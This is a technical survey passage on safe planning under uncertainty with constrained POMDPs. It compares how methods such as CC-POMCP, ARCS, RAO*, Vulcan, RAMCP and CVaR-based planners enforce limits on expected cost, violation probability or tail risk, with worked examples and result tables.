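Column generation and ordinary dual ascent solve a whole POMDP for each price λ. CC-POMCP, Lee and colleagues' planner, instead adjusts λ while it searches. It builds on POMCP, a tree search that needs only a simulator of the problem. CC-POMCP stores an average reward and an average cost for each action. It simulates the action with the highest score, which is the average reward minus λ times the average cost, plus the usual bonus for rarely tried actions. After each simulation, it raises λ if the estimated cost from the current belief is over the limit and lowers it otherwise.

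When the search ends, several actions may be nearly tied at the final price. CC-POMCP then uses a small linear program to set the probability of choosing each one, so that the expected cost is as close as possible to the limit. After acting, it calculates a new limit for the rest of the run. On Kim and colleagues' example, it converged to the randomised policy that earns 0.95.

Larger tests used Rocksample, in which a simulated Mars rover must find and collect good rocks on a grid. Each rock check and each action with a negative reward added a cost of 1, and the limit on expected discounted cost was 1. On a grid with 3,201 states, CC-POMCP earned 11.4 points at a cost of 0.79, while CALP earned 12.8 at a cost of 0.78. On a grid with 12,544 states, CALP exceeded the limit, while CC-POMCP's cost was 0.56. CC-POMCP also met the limit on a grid with more than seven million states.

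Lee and colleagues compared it with a simpler planner that maximises reward but blocks any action whose estimated cost exceeds the limit. The simpler planner incurred costs between 12.7 and 16.3, against a limit of 1. Early in its search, every action's estimated cost was above the limit, so it blocked them all and chose at random. A hard cut-off on noisy estimates can therefore be far less safe than a penalty.

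CC-POMCP was also tested on the video game Pong, which it could observe fully. The cost grew with the paddle's distance from the centre, and the first player to reach 21 points won.

| Limit on discounted cost | Actual cost | Average score, CC-POMCP to opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 200 (no effect) | 133.0 | 21.0 to 0.0 |
| 100 | 99.9 | 20.7 to 1.4 |
| 50 | 50.0 | 20.7 to 2.8 |
| 30 | 30.4 | 13.2 to 13.2 |
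| 20 | 25.4 | 2.2 to 20.1 |

For limits of 100, 50 and 30, the planner kept the cost within about 1 percent of the limit, without a separate search for a penalty in each case. When the limit was 20, the planner exceeded it by a quarter and lost nearly every point, so stating the limit directly doesn't guarantee that an approximate solver will meet it.

CC-POMCP handles only a finite list of actions and observations. Jamgochian and colleagues extended it to continuous ones with progressive widening, which adds a new action or observation to the tree only after enough visits to the existing ones. They built three solvers this way. One test was the LightDark problem, in which the agent earns 100 points for stopping at the goal and incurs a cost for each step beyond the cliff. In Van der Pol Tag, the agent chases a moving target with a limit on how often it may use a precise sensor. In Spillpoint,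 the planner should inject carbon dioxide underground without causing leaks. Each entry gives the average reward and then the average cost.

| Solver | LightDark, limit 0.1 | Van der Pol Tag, limit 2.5 | Spillpoint, limit 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPOMCPOW | 17.1 / 0.090 | 24.5 / 1.57 | 3.93 / 0.001 |
| CPFT-DPW | 51.9 / 0.044 | −0.6 / 1.05 | 4.19 / 0.001 |
| CPOMCP-DPW | −6.5 / 0.000 | 12.5 / 1.71 | 3.17 / 0.001 |

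All three solvers stayed under the limits of 0.1 and 2.5, but their rewards differed greatly. In LightDark, the solver that earned the most also incurred less than half the permitted cost. The choice of solver mattered more here than fine-tuning the limit would.

Jamgochian and colleagues traced some of the excess caution to the way the search averages costs. The search tries dangerous actions as well as safe ones and includes their costs in the average for every earlier action, even though the agent would later avoid them. In LightDark, a first move of 5 is safe because the agent can still recover, but the search estimated its cost at 0.32, over three times the limit. The researchers changed the search to pass back only the cost of the safest next action. The estimate for a move of 5 fell to zero, and the agent chose that move most often. The new estimate can be too low, because the agent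 may later take an action that isn't the safest.

CPOMCPOW was also compared in LightDark with its unconstrained counterpart, run at a range of fixed penalties. At the same cost, CPOMCPOW earned more than any mixture of the penalised results. Either the penalised search returned policies that were not the best for their penalties, or the penalties tried were too far apart. The constrained objective itself can't explain the gap, because exact solutions over the full range of penalties would trace the upper concave envelope, and no policy lies above that envelope. The result is still a practical reason for a designer who has to use approximate search to prefer the constrained solver.

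### One price for the whole tree

CC-POMCP uses the same λ at every point in the tree, although some situations call for more caution than others. *Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent* (Stocco, Chundi and colleagues, 2024) shows with a small example how this can misguide the search. The agent may incur a cost of at most 1, and the best outcome within that limit requires action a₁ followed by a₂. With a high λ, the search explores a cautious outcome with little reward, and with a low λ, it explores a rewarding outcome that exceeds the limit. No λ makes it concentrate on the best permitted outcome.

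Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent first chooses between a cautious outcome, worth 2 points at no cost, and a fork. The fork offers a middle outcome, worth 5 points at a cost of 1, and a high-cost outcome, worth 10 points at a cost of 2. No single λ makes the middle outcome the best of the three, because it beats the cautious one only when λ is below 3 and the high-cost one only when λ is above 5. The agent can reach the middle outcome if each decision has its own multiplier, such as 2 at the start and 6 at the fork. At the fork, the middle outcome scores 5 − 6 = −1 and the high-cost one scores 10 − 12 = −2, so the agent prefers the middle one. At the start, the fork is then worth 5 − 2 = 3, which beats the cautious outcome's 2.

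The middle outcome lies below the envelope, like the delivery robot's careful route. If the limit applies only to average cost, a fair coin toss between the cautious outcome and the high-cost one also has an average cost of 1 and earns 6 points on average, one more than the middle outcome. Separate multipliers therefore help a designer who wants the best deterministic plan, but in this example they don't improve on the best randomised one. They also wouldn't help the delivery robot, which makes only one decision.

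In Stocco and colleagues' method, each history of actions and observations in the tree has its own multiplier. It starts at the preceding history's multiplier, and the search then adjusts it according to the cost allowance left at that point. They added this to CC-POMCP and CPOMCPOW and got the following results, where a run counts as a violation if its total cost exceeds the limit.

| Problem | Multipliers | Reward | Average cost | Limit | Runs over the limit |
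|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | One | −4.83 | 0.66 | 0.9 | 59% |
| Tiger | One per history | −16.17 | 0.30 | 0.9 | 27% |
| LightDark | One | 30.31 | 0.092 | 0.1 | 10% |
| LightDark | One per history | 28.00 | 0.017 | 0.1 | 2% |
| Spillpoint | One | 3.90 | 0.001 | 0 | 80% |
| Spillpoint | One per history | 3.93 | 0.001 | 0 | 90% |

In the tiger problem, the single multiplier settled at a low value and the agent opened a door immediately. With separate multipliers, the values were higher at the start than later, and the agent listened first. In LightDark, the share of runs that began with the safe move of 5 rose from 65 to 82 percent. Separate multipliers made no clear difference in Spillpoint, which had only ten runs per solver. Stocco and colleagues explain that a single high multiplier is enough when the limit allows no cost at all.

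The tiger results also show how weak a limit on average cost can be. With one multiplier, the average cost was 0.66, under the limit of 0.9, but 59 percent of runs exceeded it. By the definition of a constrained POMDP, the original planner did better, because it met the limit and earned more reward. Stocco and colleagues consider the new planner safer because fewer of its runs exceeded the limit. For a designer who agrees with them, a limit on average cost is the wrong constraint, because what matters is the cost of each run.

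Each multiplier has to converge separately, so the search may take longer. Like the planners it modifies, the method provides no guarantee about the limit if the search stops early.

### Recent guarantees

*Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (2025) keeps the multiplier λ but uses it to limit the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost of the worst x% of runs, for a chosen x. A planner can then no longer offset very high-cost runs with many low-cost ones. The search updates λ after each simulated run, and the policy depends on how much of the allowance remains.

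*Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that has no model and learns only by acting. It remembers its last l actions and the observations around them, and treats this fixed-length window as if it were the full state. In each round, it shifts its policy towards actions that score well at the current λ and then adjusts λ as in dual ascent.

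Forgetting the past introduces an error in the expected cost as well as in the reward, so a policy that seems to meet the limit may break it. Zaccaria and colleagues assume that old information loses its influence on the belief by a factor of at least 1 − κ at each step. The error is then at most

2 × (1 − κ)^l / (1 − γ)².

If the designer lowers the limit by this amount, every policy that meets the lower limit in the simplified problem also meets the original limit in the real one.

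The error shrinks quickly as the window grows, but the number of possible windows grows quickly too. With γ = 0.9 and κ = 0.5, a window of ten actions reduces the error to about 0.2, where total cost can range from 0 to 10. The paper's test problem, a grid of 49 squares with four actions and five observations, has about 51 trillion possible windows of that length. Longer windows gave better results in the test.

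Zaccaria and colleagues prove a theorem that bounds how far the agent falls short of the best reward and how far it exceeds the limit after any number of rounds. They believe it is the first such result for an agent that learns in a constrained POMDP. The part of the error that comes from stopping early shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. Both bounds apply to the average over all rounds, and Zaccaria and colleagues state that they don't cover individual policies, including the final one. A designer who deploys the final policy therefore has to measure its violation probability separately.

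## Choosing what the limit applies to

A designer who states a limit separately must still decide which quantity it limits and when in a run it applies. A limit that applies only at the start can let an agent go into a danger it has just detected. A stricter limit can stop the agent from doing work it could do at an acceptable risk.

### An average that permits a bad decision

*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) describes a rover that has to go through one of two tunnels in a cave. Tunnel A offers a higher reward, but it is rocky with probability 0.5, and driving over rocks has a cost of 10 for wheel damage. The limit on expected cost is 5. The rover gets a reading of tunnel A's terrain that is correct with probability 0.8.

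After a "rocky" reading, the probability of rocks in tunnel A is 0.8 and the expected cost of going through it is 8. The optimal policy for the constrained POMDP still enters tunnel A, even though tunnel B is available. A "rocky" reading comes up half the time, and the expected cost after the opposite reading is only 2, so the average is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5, which just meets the limit. In a simplified version with rewards, this policy earns 12 points, while choosing tunnel B from the start earns 10.

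Ho and colleagues call this behaviour "stochastic self-destruction". Banning randomised policies doesn't prevent it, because the rover's policy is deterministic. The randomness comes instead from the sensor reading, which determines whether a run ends up above or below the limit.

Limiting the overall probability of damage doesn't prevent the rover from taking a high risk after a particular reading either. If the rover may damage its wheels in at most 50 percent of runs, always entering tunnel A meets that limit exactly, although the risk after a "rocky" reading is 80 percent.

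Like the coin toss between delivery routes, the policy suits an operator who counts total damage over many runs, but not one who judges each run as it happens.

The policy also fails if the rover replans. After a "rocky" reading, a planner that starts afresh with a limit of 5 will choose tunnel B, and the rover would have done better to commit to tunnel B at the start. Ho and colleagues measured this effect using Walraven and Spaan's column generation. The rover earned 12.00 points when it followed the original plan to the end and 6.12 when it recomputed the plan at every step.

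### A limit at every history

Their remedy is to apply the limit at every point in the run. For each history h that the agent can reach after t steps, the policy has to satisfy

W(h) + γ^t × C(π, b) ≤ ĉ,

where W(h) is the expected cost so far, C(π, b) is the expected cost from the current belief b onwards, and ĉ is the original limit. Ho and colleagues call a problem with this rule a recursively constrained POMDP. Entering tunnel A after a "rocky" reading would bring the left side to 8, so the rule forbids it.

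With a 5 percent limit, the rule also makes the delivery robot take its careful route, because it forbids the direct route even after the coin lands on heads.

Ho and colleagues prove that a recursively constrained POMDP always has a deterministic optimal policy if some policy meets all the limits. When a policy randomises between two actions, the limit applies again right after the agent takes either one, so each action has to meet the limit on its own and the agent can just take the better one.

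This kind of limit can also be too strict. Suppose the robot at the vehicle lane has its two-reading sensor and a limit of 3.5 percent. If it follows the sensor, its violation probability is 3 percent, counting the runs in which a "hazard" reading keeps it from crossing. After a "clear" reading, the risk of crossing is 4.2 percent, so a limit at every history forbids the crossing, and the robot earns nothing instead of 7.1 points.

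The rule bounds the expected cost given what the agent knows, so individual runs can still go over the limit. Ho and colleagues consider banning every possible violation too conservative for an agent that can't observe its true state.

Their solver, ARCS, searches a tree of histories and stores each history's remaining cost allowance. A step with expected cost c changes an allowance d to (d − c) / γ. Like Undurti and How's algorithm, ARCS uses a cautious policy at the ends of the branches, and it discards a branch when even the lowest possible cost exceeds its allowance. The table compares ARCS with column generation, with and without replanning. Each entry gives the reward, then the share of runs in which the allowance fell below zero.

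| Problem | Column generation | Column generation, replanning | ARCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cave example | 12.00 / 51% | 6.12 / 0% | 10.00 / 0% |
| Tiger | −1.69 / 75% | −2.98 / 14% | −5.75 / 0% |
| Rocksample, 4 rocks | 10.43 / 51% | 1.68 / 78% | 6.52 / 0% |
| Rocksample, 7 rocks | 11.98 / 41% | 9.64 / 18% | 11.77 / 0% |
| Rocksample, 8 rocks | 10.78 / 36% | 11.17 / 20% | 6.61 / 0% |
| Larger cave | 1.61 / 50% | 1.22 / 31% | 1.03 / 0% |

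The comparison of violation rates favours ARCS because ARCS enforces exactly the rule that the rates measure. Column generation solved a different problem, and its average costs were generally within the limit. The figures do show that the rover's behaviour is not limited to one example. In the larger cave, the column-generation policy took tunnel A about half the time even after observing rocks there.

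The rule's effect on reward is harder to judge. ARCS earned 2 percent less than column generation with seven rocks and 39 percent less with eight, but some of that gap comes from ARCS's weaker search, which may never finish on some problems. When Ho and colleagues set the limit so high that it had no effect, ARCS reached only 15.3 points on the seven-rock problem after 1,000 seconds, while column generation reached 24.0.

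### Execution risk

A chance constraint bounds the probability that a run contains any violation. To enforce one, a planner has to compute the remaining risk at each point. *RAO* (Santana, Thiébaux and Williams, 2016) derives this quantity for POMDPs and calls it execution risk, the probability of a violation now or later, given the agent's history and policy.

Let r be the probability that the agent is breaking the constraint at this moment. Its execution risk is then

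r + (1 − r) × Σ P(o) × (execution risk after reading o),

where the sum runs over the possible next readings, and the probabilities and later beliefs assume that the agent is not in violation now. If r is 0.01 and two equally likely readings lead to later risks of 0.02 and 0.06, the execution risk is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.04, or just under 5 percent. The assumption prevents double counting, so the formula gives the probability of at least one violation and not the expected number. An agent that observes its state fully always knows whether r is 0 or 1. In a POMDP, the agent may already have broken the constraint without noticing.

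Santana and colleagues' solver, RAO*, works forward from the initial belief and builds a graph of the beliefs the agent could reach. An optimistic estimate of reward directs the search to promising actions. The solver uses a second estimate, which never exceeds the true execution risk, to identify branches it can discard.

In the lane example, suppose the limit is 5 percent on the whole run. A "hazard" reading has a probability of 0.29, and crossing after it has a risk of 0.586, which adds 0.17 to the risk of the run. This exceeds the limit even if every other branch is perfectly safe, so the solver can discard the branch at once. Crossing after "clear" adds 0.71 × 0.042 = 0.03, so the solver keeps that branch. It would also keep it with a limit of 3.5 percent on the whole run, but a 3.5 percent limit at every history would forbid that crossing because its risk after "clear" is 4.2 percent.

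The limit on a branch therefore depends on how rare the branch is. After a "hazard" reading, the robot could take an action with a risk of up to 17 percent (0.05 / 0.29) if it took no risk anywhere else. So a chance constraint on the whole run still allows behaviour like the rover's.

RAO* returns the best deterministic policy for a fixed number of steps. Santana and colleagues tested it on power supply restoration and autonomous science agents, and *Risk-Aware Reasoning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) proposes it as the high-level planner for a self-driving car. Ayton and Williams say it solves very large problems quickly when its two estimates are good. They add that good estimates are hard to construct for an unfamiliar environment, and that in the worst case the solver lists every policy.

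An underestimate of risk can safely be used to discard branches, because it never removes an acceptable one, but it cannot certify that a policy satisfies the constraint. *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (2022) makes this point about earlier pruning methods, which can leave actions in the tree that violate the constraint, so the planner still has to check each remaining action.

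The danger is greatest when the search stops early. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a risk limit of 2/3. RAO* has explored every state that matters except one, and its simplest estimate sets the risk of that state to zero, so it reports a risk of 1/4 for its current policy. The true risk is 3/4, because every path through the unexplored state adds more risk. A robot that has to act when its planning time runs out needs an upper bound on risk, and Undurti and How's cautious policy comes closer to providing one.

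### Testing one history at a time

Ayton and Williams's planner, Vulcan, uses a stricter condition that it can check for each history separately, so it doesn't have to plan all branches together. If every safe history a policy can produce meets this condition, the whole policy meets the risk limit.

A simplified condition for a constant limit shows why this works. It requires that, for each history, the product of the probabilities of surviving each step be at least 1 − δ. The policy's overall chance of survival is a weighted average of these products, so it must also be at least 1 − δ.

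The reverse isn't true. Suppose the limit is 10 percent and the first step has a 4 percent chance of failure. The second step's chance of failure is then either 8 percent or zero, with equal probability. The policy's total risk is 1 − 0.96 × 0.96, or 7.8 percent, which is within the limit. But the product for the more dangerous history is 0.96 × 0.92 = 0.883, below the required 0.9, so the condition rules the policy out.

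Vulcan at first treats every safe history as acceptable. When its tree search reaches the end of a history that fails the condition, it deletes the last action and continues without it. It needs no estimate of future risk. Ayton and Williams report that it ran 50 to 600 times faster than methods that go through the whole state space, and over ten times faster than heuristic search on large problems. On problems small enough to solve exactly, its policies got a few percent less reward on average than the best ones. It planned for a problem with about 3.5 × 10^13 states in three minutes.

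The developers ran these tests themselves, on problems where the agent fully observes its state. Ayton and Williams don't expect the method to suit problems with few states, many loops and long horizons, because it treats each history as distinct. When the search ends early, it has checked some unlikely outcomes only part of the way to the horizon.

They count the few percent as lost reward. For a designer who doesn't want a safe branch to make up for a dangerous one, the limit is supposed to cause some of that loss.

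A planner can also separate the steps by splitting the limit between them. Tech Briefs describes a planner, demonstrated in a simulated Mars landing, that divides one limit on the whole mission into smaller limits. A robot that has to make ten crossings with a total limit of 5 percent could allow 0.5 percent for each, because the chance of at least one violation is never more than the sum of the separate chances. How the planner divides the limit matters, because an equal split is wasteful if nine crossings are nearly safe and one is dangerous.

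### Randomisation under a probability limit

Chatterjee and colleagues study a limit on the outcome of a run instead of on the states it passes through. The agent maximises its expected payoff while keeping the probability that the payoff reaches a threshold at or above a stated level. They compare a policy that yields 10,000 with probability 1/100 and otherwise nothing with one that yields 100 with probability 99/100 and otherwise nothing. The first has the higher average, 100 against 99, but the second is more sensible in many settings. Only the second meets a requirement that the payoff be at least 100 in at least 95 percent of runs.

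They point out that under such limits, the best deterministic policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best randomised one. Suppose the risk limit is 10 percent, and a robot can choose between a safe option worth 1 point and an option worth 1,000 points with a 10.1 percent risk. A deterministic robot has to take the safe option. A robot that takes the riskier option with probability 0.99, and the safe one otherwise, meets the limit and earns about 990 points on average. Raising the 1,000-point reward widens the gap without bound.

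A gap this large is a reason to reconsider the limit before adding a coin toss. If the designer has no firm reason to prefer 10 percent to 10.1 percent, raising the limit slightly gives almost the same result without randomisation. If a regulator set the limit, the coin toss may be the only way to use it fully.

Chatterjee and colleagues' planner, RAMCP, produces randomised policies and keeps an upper bound on risk. The bound starts at 1, because before any search the planner can't rule out a failure probability of 1. It falls as simulations find histories whose payoff reaches the threshold. A linear program over the explored part of the tree then sets the probability of each action. The agent must be able to observe its rewards so that it can track how far its payoff is from the threshold.

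### The average of the worst outcomes

A chance constraint treats a scratch and a wrecked vehicle alike, as long as both count as violations. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, takes severity into account by averaging the cost of the worst share α of outcomes. Formally, for a random cost X, it is the lowest value over all w of

w + E[max(X − w, 0)] / α.

At α = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as α approaches zero it approaches the worst possible cost.

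Suppose a collision happens in 5 percent of runs and every other run has no cost. With α = 0.1, half of the runs in the worst tenth have a collision. The CVaR is 5 if a collision has a cost of 10 and 50 if it has a cost of 100, but the violation probability is 5 percent in both cases.

For a constraint that the agent either breaks or keeps, a CVaR limit adds nothing to a limit on the violation probability, and the designer has to choose both α and the limit instead of a single probability. If a violation has a cost of 1 and occurs with probability p, the CVaR equals p / α, up to a maximum of 1. Limiting it to 0.5 at α = 0.1 is therefore the same as limiting the violation probability to 5 percent.

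Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost*, distinguish three places where a POMDP planner can apply CVaR. Applying it to the total cost of the run requires tracking the whole distribution of costs. Applying it at each step to the beliefs the agent might hold next makes the planner pessimistic about future readings. Their method applies it to the cost of the current step, given the agent's uncertainty about its present state. The planner then averages over only the worst α of the states it might be in, and the rest of the search stays the same, so the method works with existing solvers. The method changes the planner's objective but doesn't set a limit.

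They added it to two tree-search planners and ran 500 tests for each combination, with α = 0.1. In one task, the agent has to push an object to a goal along a route that passes close to an obstacle. The last column shows the average number of collisions divided by the success rate.

| Planner | CVaR applied to | Collisions per run | Reached the goal | Collisions per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
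| PFT-DPW | Nothing | 2.83 | 68% | 4.2 |
| PFT-DPW | Next beliefs | 3.60 | 59% | 6.1 |
| PFT-DPW | Current cost | 1.78 | 27% | 6.6 |
| POMCPOW | Nothing | 2.79 | 64% | 4.4 |
| POMCPOW | Next beliefs | 2.18 | 71% | 3.1 |
| POMCPOW | Current cost | 1.66 | 33% | 5.0 |

The new method cut collisions by about 40 percent but roughly halved the success rate. An operator who repeats the task until it succeeds would see more collisions with the method than without it, because so many runs miss the goal. The average return barely reflects this. For POMCPOW it fell only from −12.2 to −13.9, because the reduction in collisions offset most of the loss from missed goals.

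The method did much better on the other tasks. In a pursuit task with two danger zones, the average number of steps in a zone fell from 4.03 to 0.04 with POMCPOW, and the agent still always caught its target. The zones gave +10 points with probability 0.9 and −90 with probability 0.1, which averages to zero, so avoiding them would not raise an ordinary planner's average score. The method did better here because the agent could go around the zones and still finish the task.

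### Whether α is easier to set than M

Pariente and Indelman attribute the low success rate to the choice of α and say that intermediate values trade collisions against success. They varied α only on two other tasks, where every planner in the main tests always reached the goal. It is therefore unknown how results on the pushing task change with α, and they could change in steps.

The robot at the lane does change its behavior in steps as α varies. Crossing earns 10 points, a collision loses M = 100, and after a "clear" reading the belief in a hazard is 0.042. An ordinary planner expects to lose 4.2 points to collisions, less than crossing earns, so it crosses. With α = 0.1, the planner averages the loss over the worst tenth of the probability, which includes the entire 0.042 chance of a hazard. That average is 100 × 0.042 / 0.1 = 42 points, so the robot refuses. As long as the belief is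 below α, this has the same effect as dividing M by α, which here raises the penalty from 100 to 1,000. The robot crosses after "clear" at α = 0.43 but never crosses at α = 0.42, so the violation probability drops from 3 percent to zero.

Unlike M, α keeps its meaning if the designer doubles every reward, because it is a share of the belief. But it doesn't replace M, because the planner still needs a penalty for a collision, and neither number is a limit on how often a violation may happen. Pariente and Indelman acknowledge that their method doesn't directly control the worst outcomes of a whole run and may underestimate that risk when costs at different steps are strongly related. A designer with a risk limit has to search over α and test the result, just as with M.

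### Learning under a chance constraint

All these planners start from a known model. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) studies an agent that fully observes its state but has to estimate from samples how its actions change that state. The probability that a run's total discounted cost exceeds a budget must be at most δ.

Testing each candidate policy separately would take far too many samples, so Lu and Yi bound the violation probability for every policy at once. They add the remaining budget to the state, much as Jiang and colleagues did for their repaired penalty, and compute the violation probability backwards from the last step. At each step they use the most pessimistic transition probabilities consistent with the samples. The resulting upper bound holds even for a policy chosen after looking at the data.

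The number of samples depends on how close the designer wants to get to the limit. If the method has to compete with policies whose violation probability is at least ρ below δ, part of the sample requirement grows with 1/ρ², so halving the margin quadruples that part. Lu and Yi prove that no method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. Their theorem assumes that each action has only a few possible outcomes and that a solver for the resulting planning problem is available. The second assumption may be harder to meet.

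If no policy passes the pessimistic test, the algorithm returns "UNRESOLVED" instead of a policy. A second version, which learns without a model, tests its final policy on fresh runs and can also return "UNRESOLVED". With one constraint, 95 percent confidence and ρ = 0.02, this test requires about 18,400 fresh runs. The policy passes only if its estimated violation probability is at least one percentage point below the limit.

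They compared the method with a limit on expected cost in a simulated power network with a battery, where the chance of exceeding an overload budget of 0.3 could be at most 15 percent. The probability that a cost exceeds 0.3 is at most its average divided by 0.3, so keeping the average at or below 0.045 guarantees the 15 percent limit. However, this excludes some acceptable policies, as does a limit on the expected number of violations.

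With 5,000 samples for each state and action, Lu and Yi's method found the best permitted policy in all 60 trials. The expected-cost method returned no policy even with 10,000 samples. With the true model, the expected-cost method's best mixture earned 4.455 points, compared with 4.464 for the best policy under the probability limit. Limiting expected cost instead of probability therefore loses only 0.2 percent of the reward in this example, and the amount of data the method needs is a larger drawback.

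### Matching the limit to the harm

If someone will audit the collision rate over many runs, the limit should apply to the violation probability measured from the start of the run. Both this probability and the audited rate average over runs, so a stricter rule would give up reward without improving the audited figure. Expected cost suits harm that builds up gradually, and CVaR is worth the extra difficulty when a few very bad runs matter more than the average.

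A limit at every history suits a designer who must justify each decision by the information the agent had at the time. To check whether such a limit is needed, the designer can find the reachable history with the highest remaining risk and ask whether an operator who saw the same readings would let the agent continue. If the operator would not, a limit on the whole run is too weak, however low the average risk is.

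The table sets out the options, with a fixed penalty for comparison.

| Quantity bounded | Guarantee | Randomisation | Computing cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fixed penalty) | None, unless the penalty is large enough to force one | Not needed | One standard solve for each penalty tried | Risk jumps at a switching value |
| Expected cost from the start | Average cost over all runs | Often needed | Repeated standard solves | Agent enters a danger it has detected |
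| Expected cost at every history | Expected cost given whatever the agent has observed | Not needed | High on larger problems | Agent refuses acceptable risks |
| Violation probability from the start (RAO*) | Share of runs with a violation, if the search finishes | Can earn much more | Depends on the quality of the risk estimate | Reported risk is too low after an early stop |
| Violation probability, tested history by history (Vulcan) | Same, where the search reaches the horizon | Not used | Low for the size of problem | Some acceptable policies are lost |
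| CVaR of a run's total cost | Average cost of the worst α of runs | Can earn more | High, since the planner tracks the whole distribution | Too few samples of the worst runs |
| None (CVaR of each step's cost in the objective) | None for the whole run | Not needed | Close to a standard solver | Agent gives up the task |
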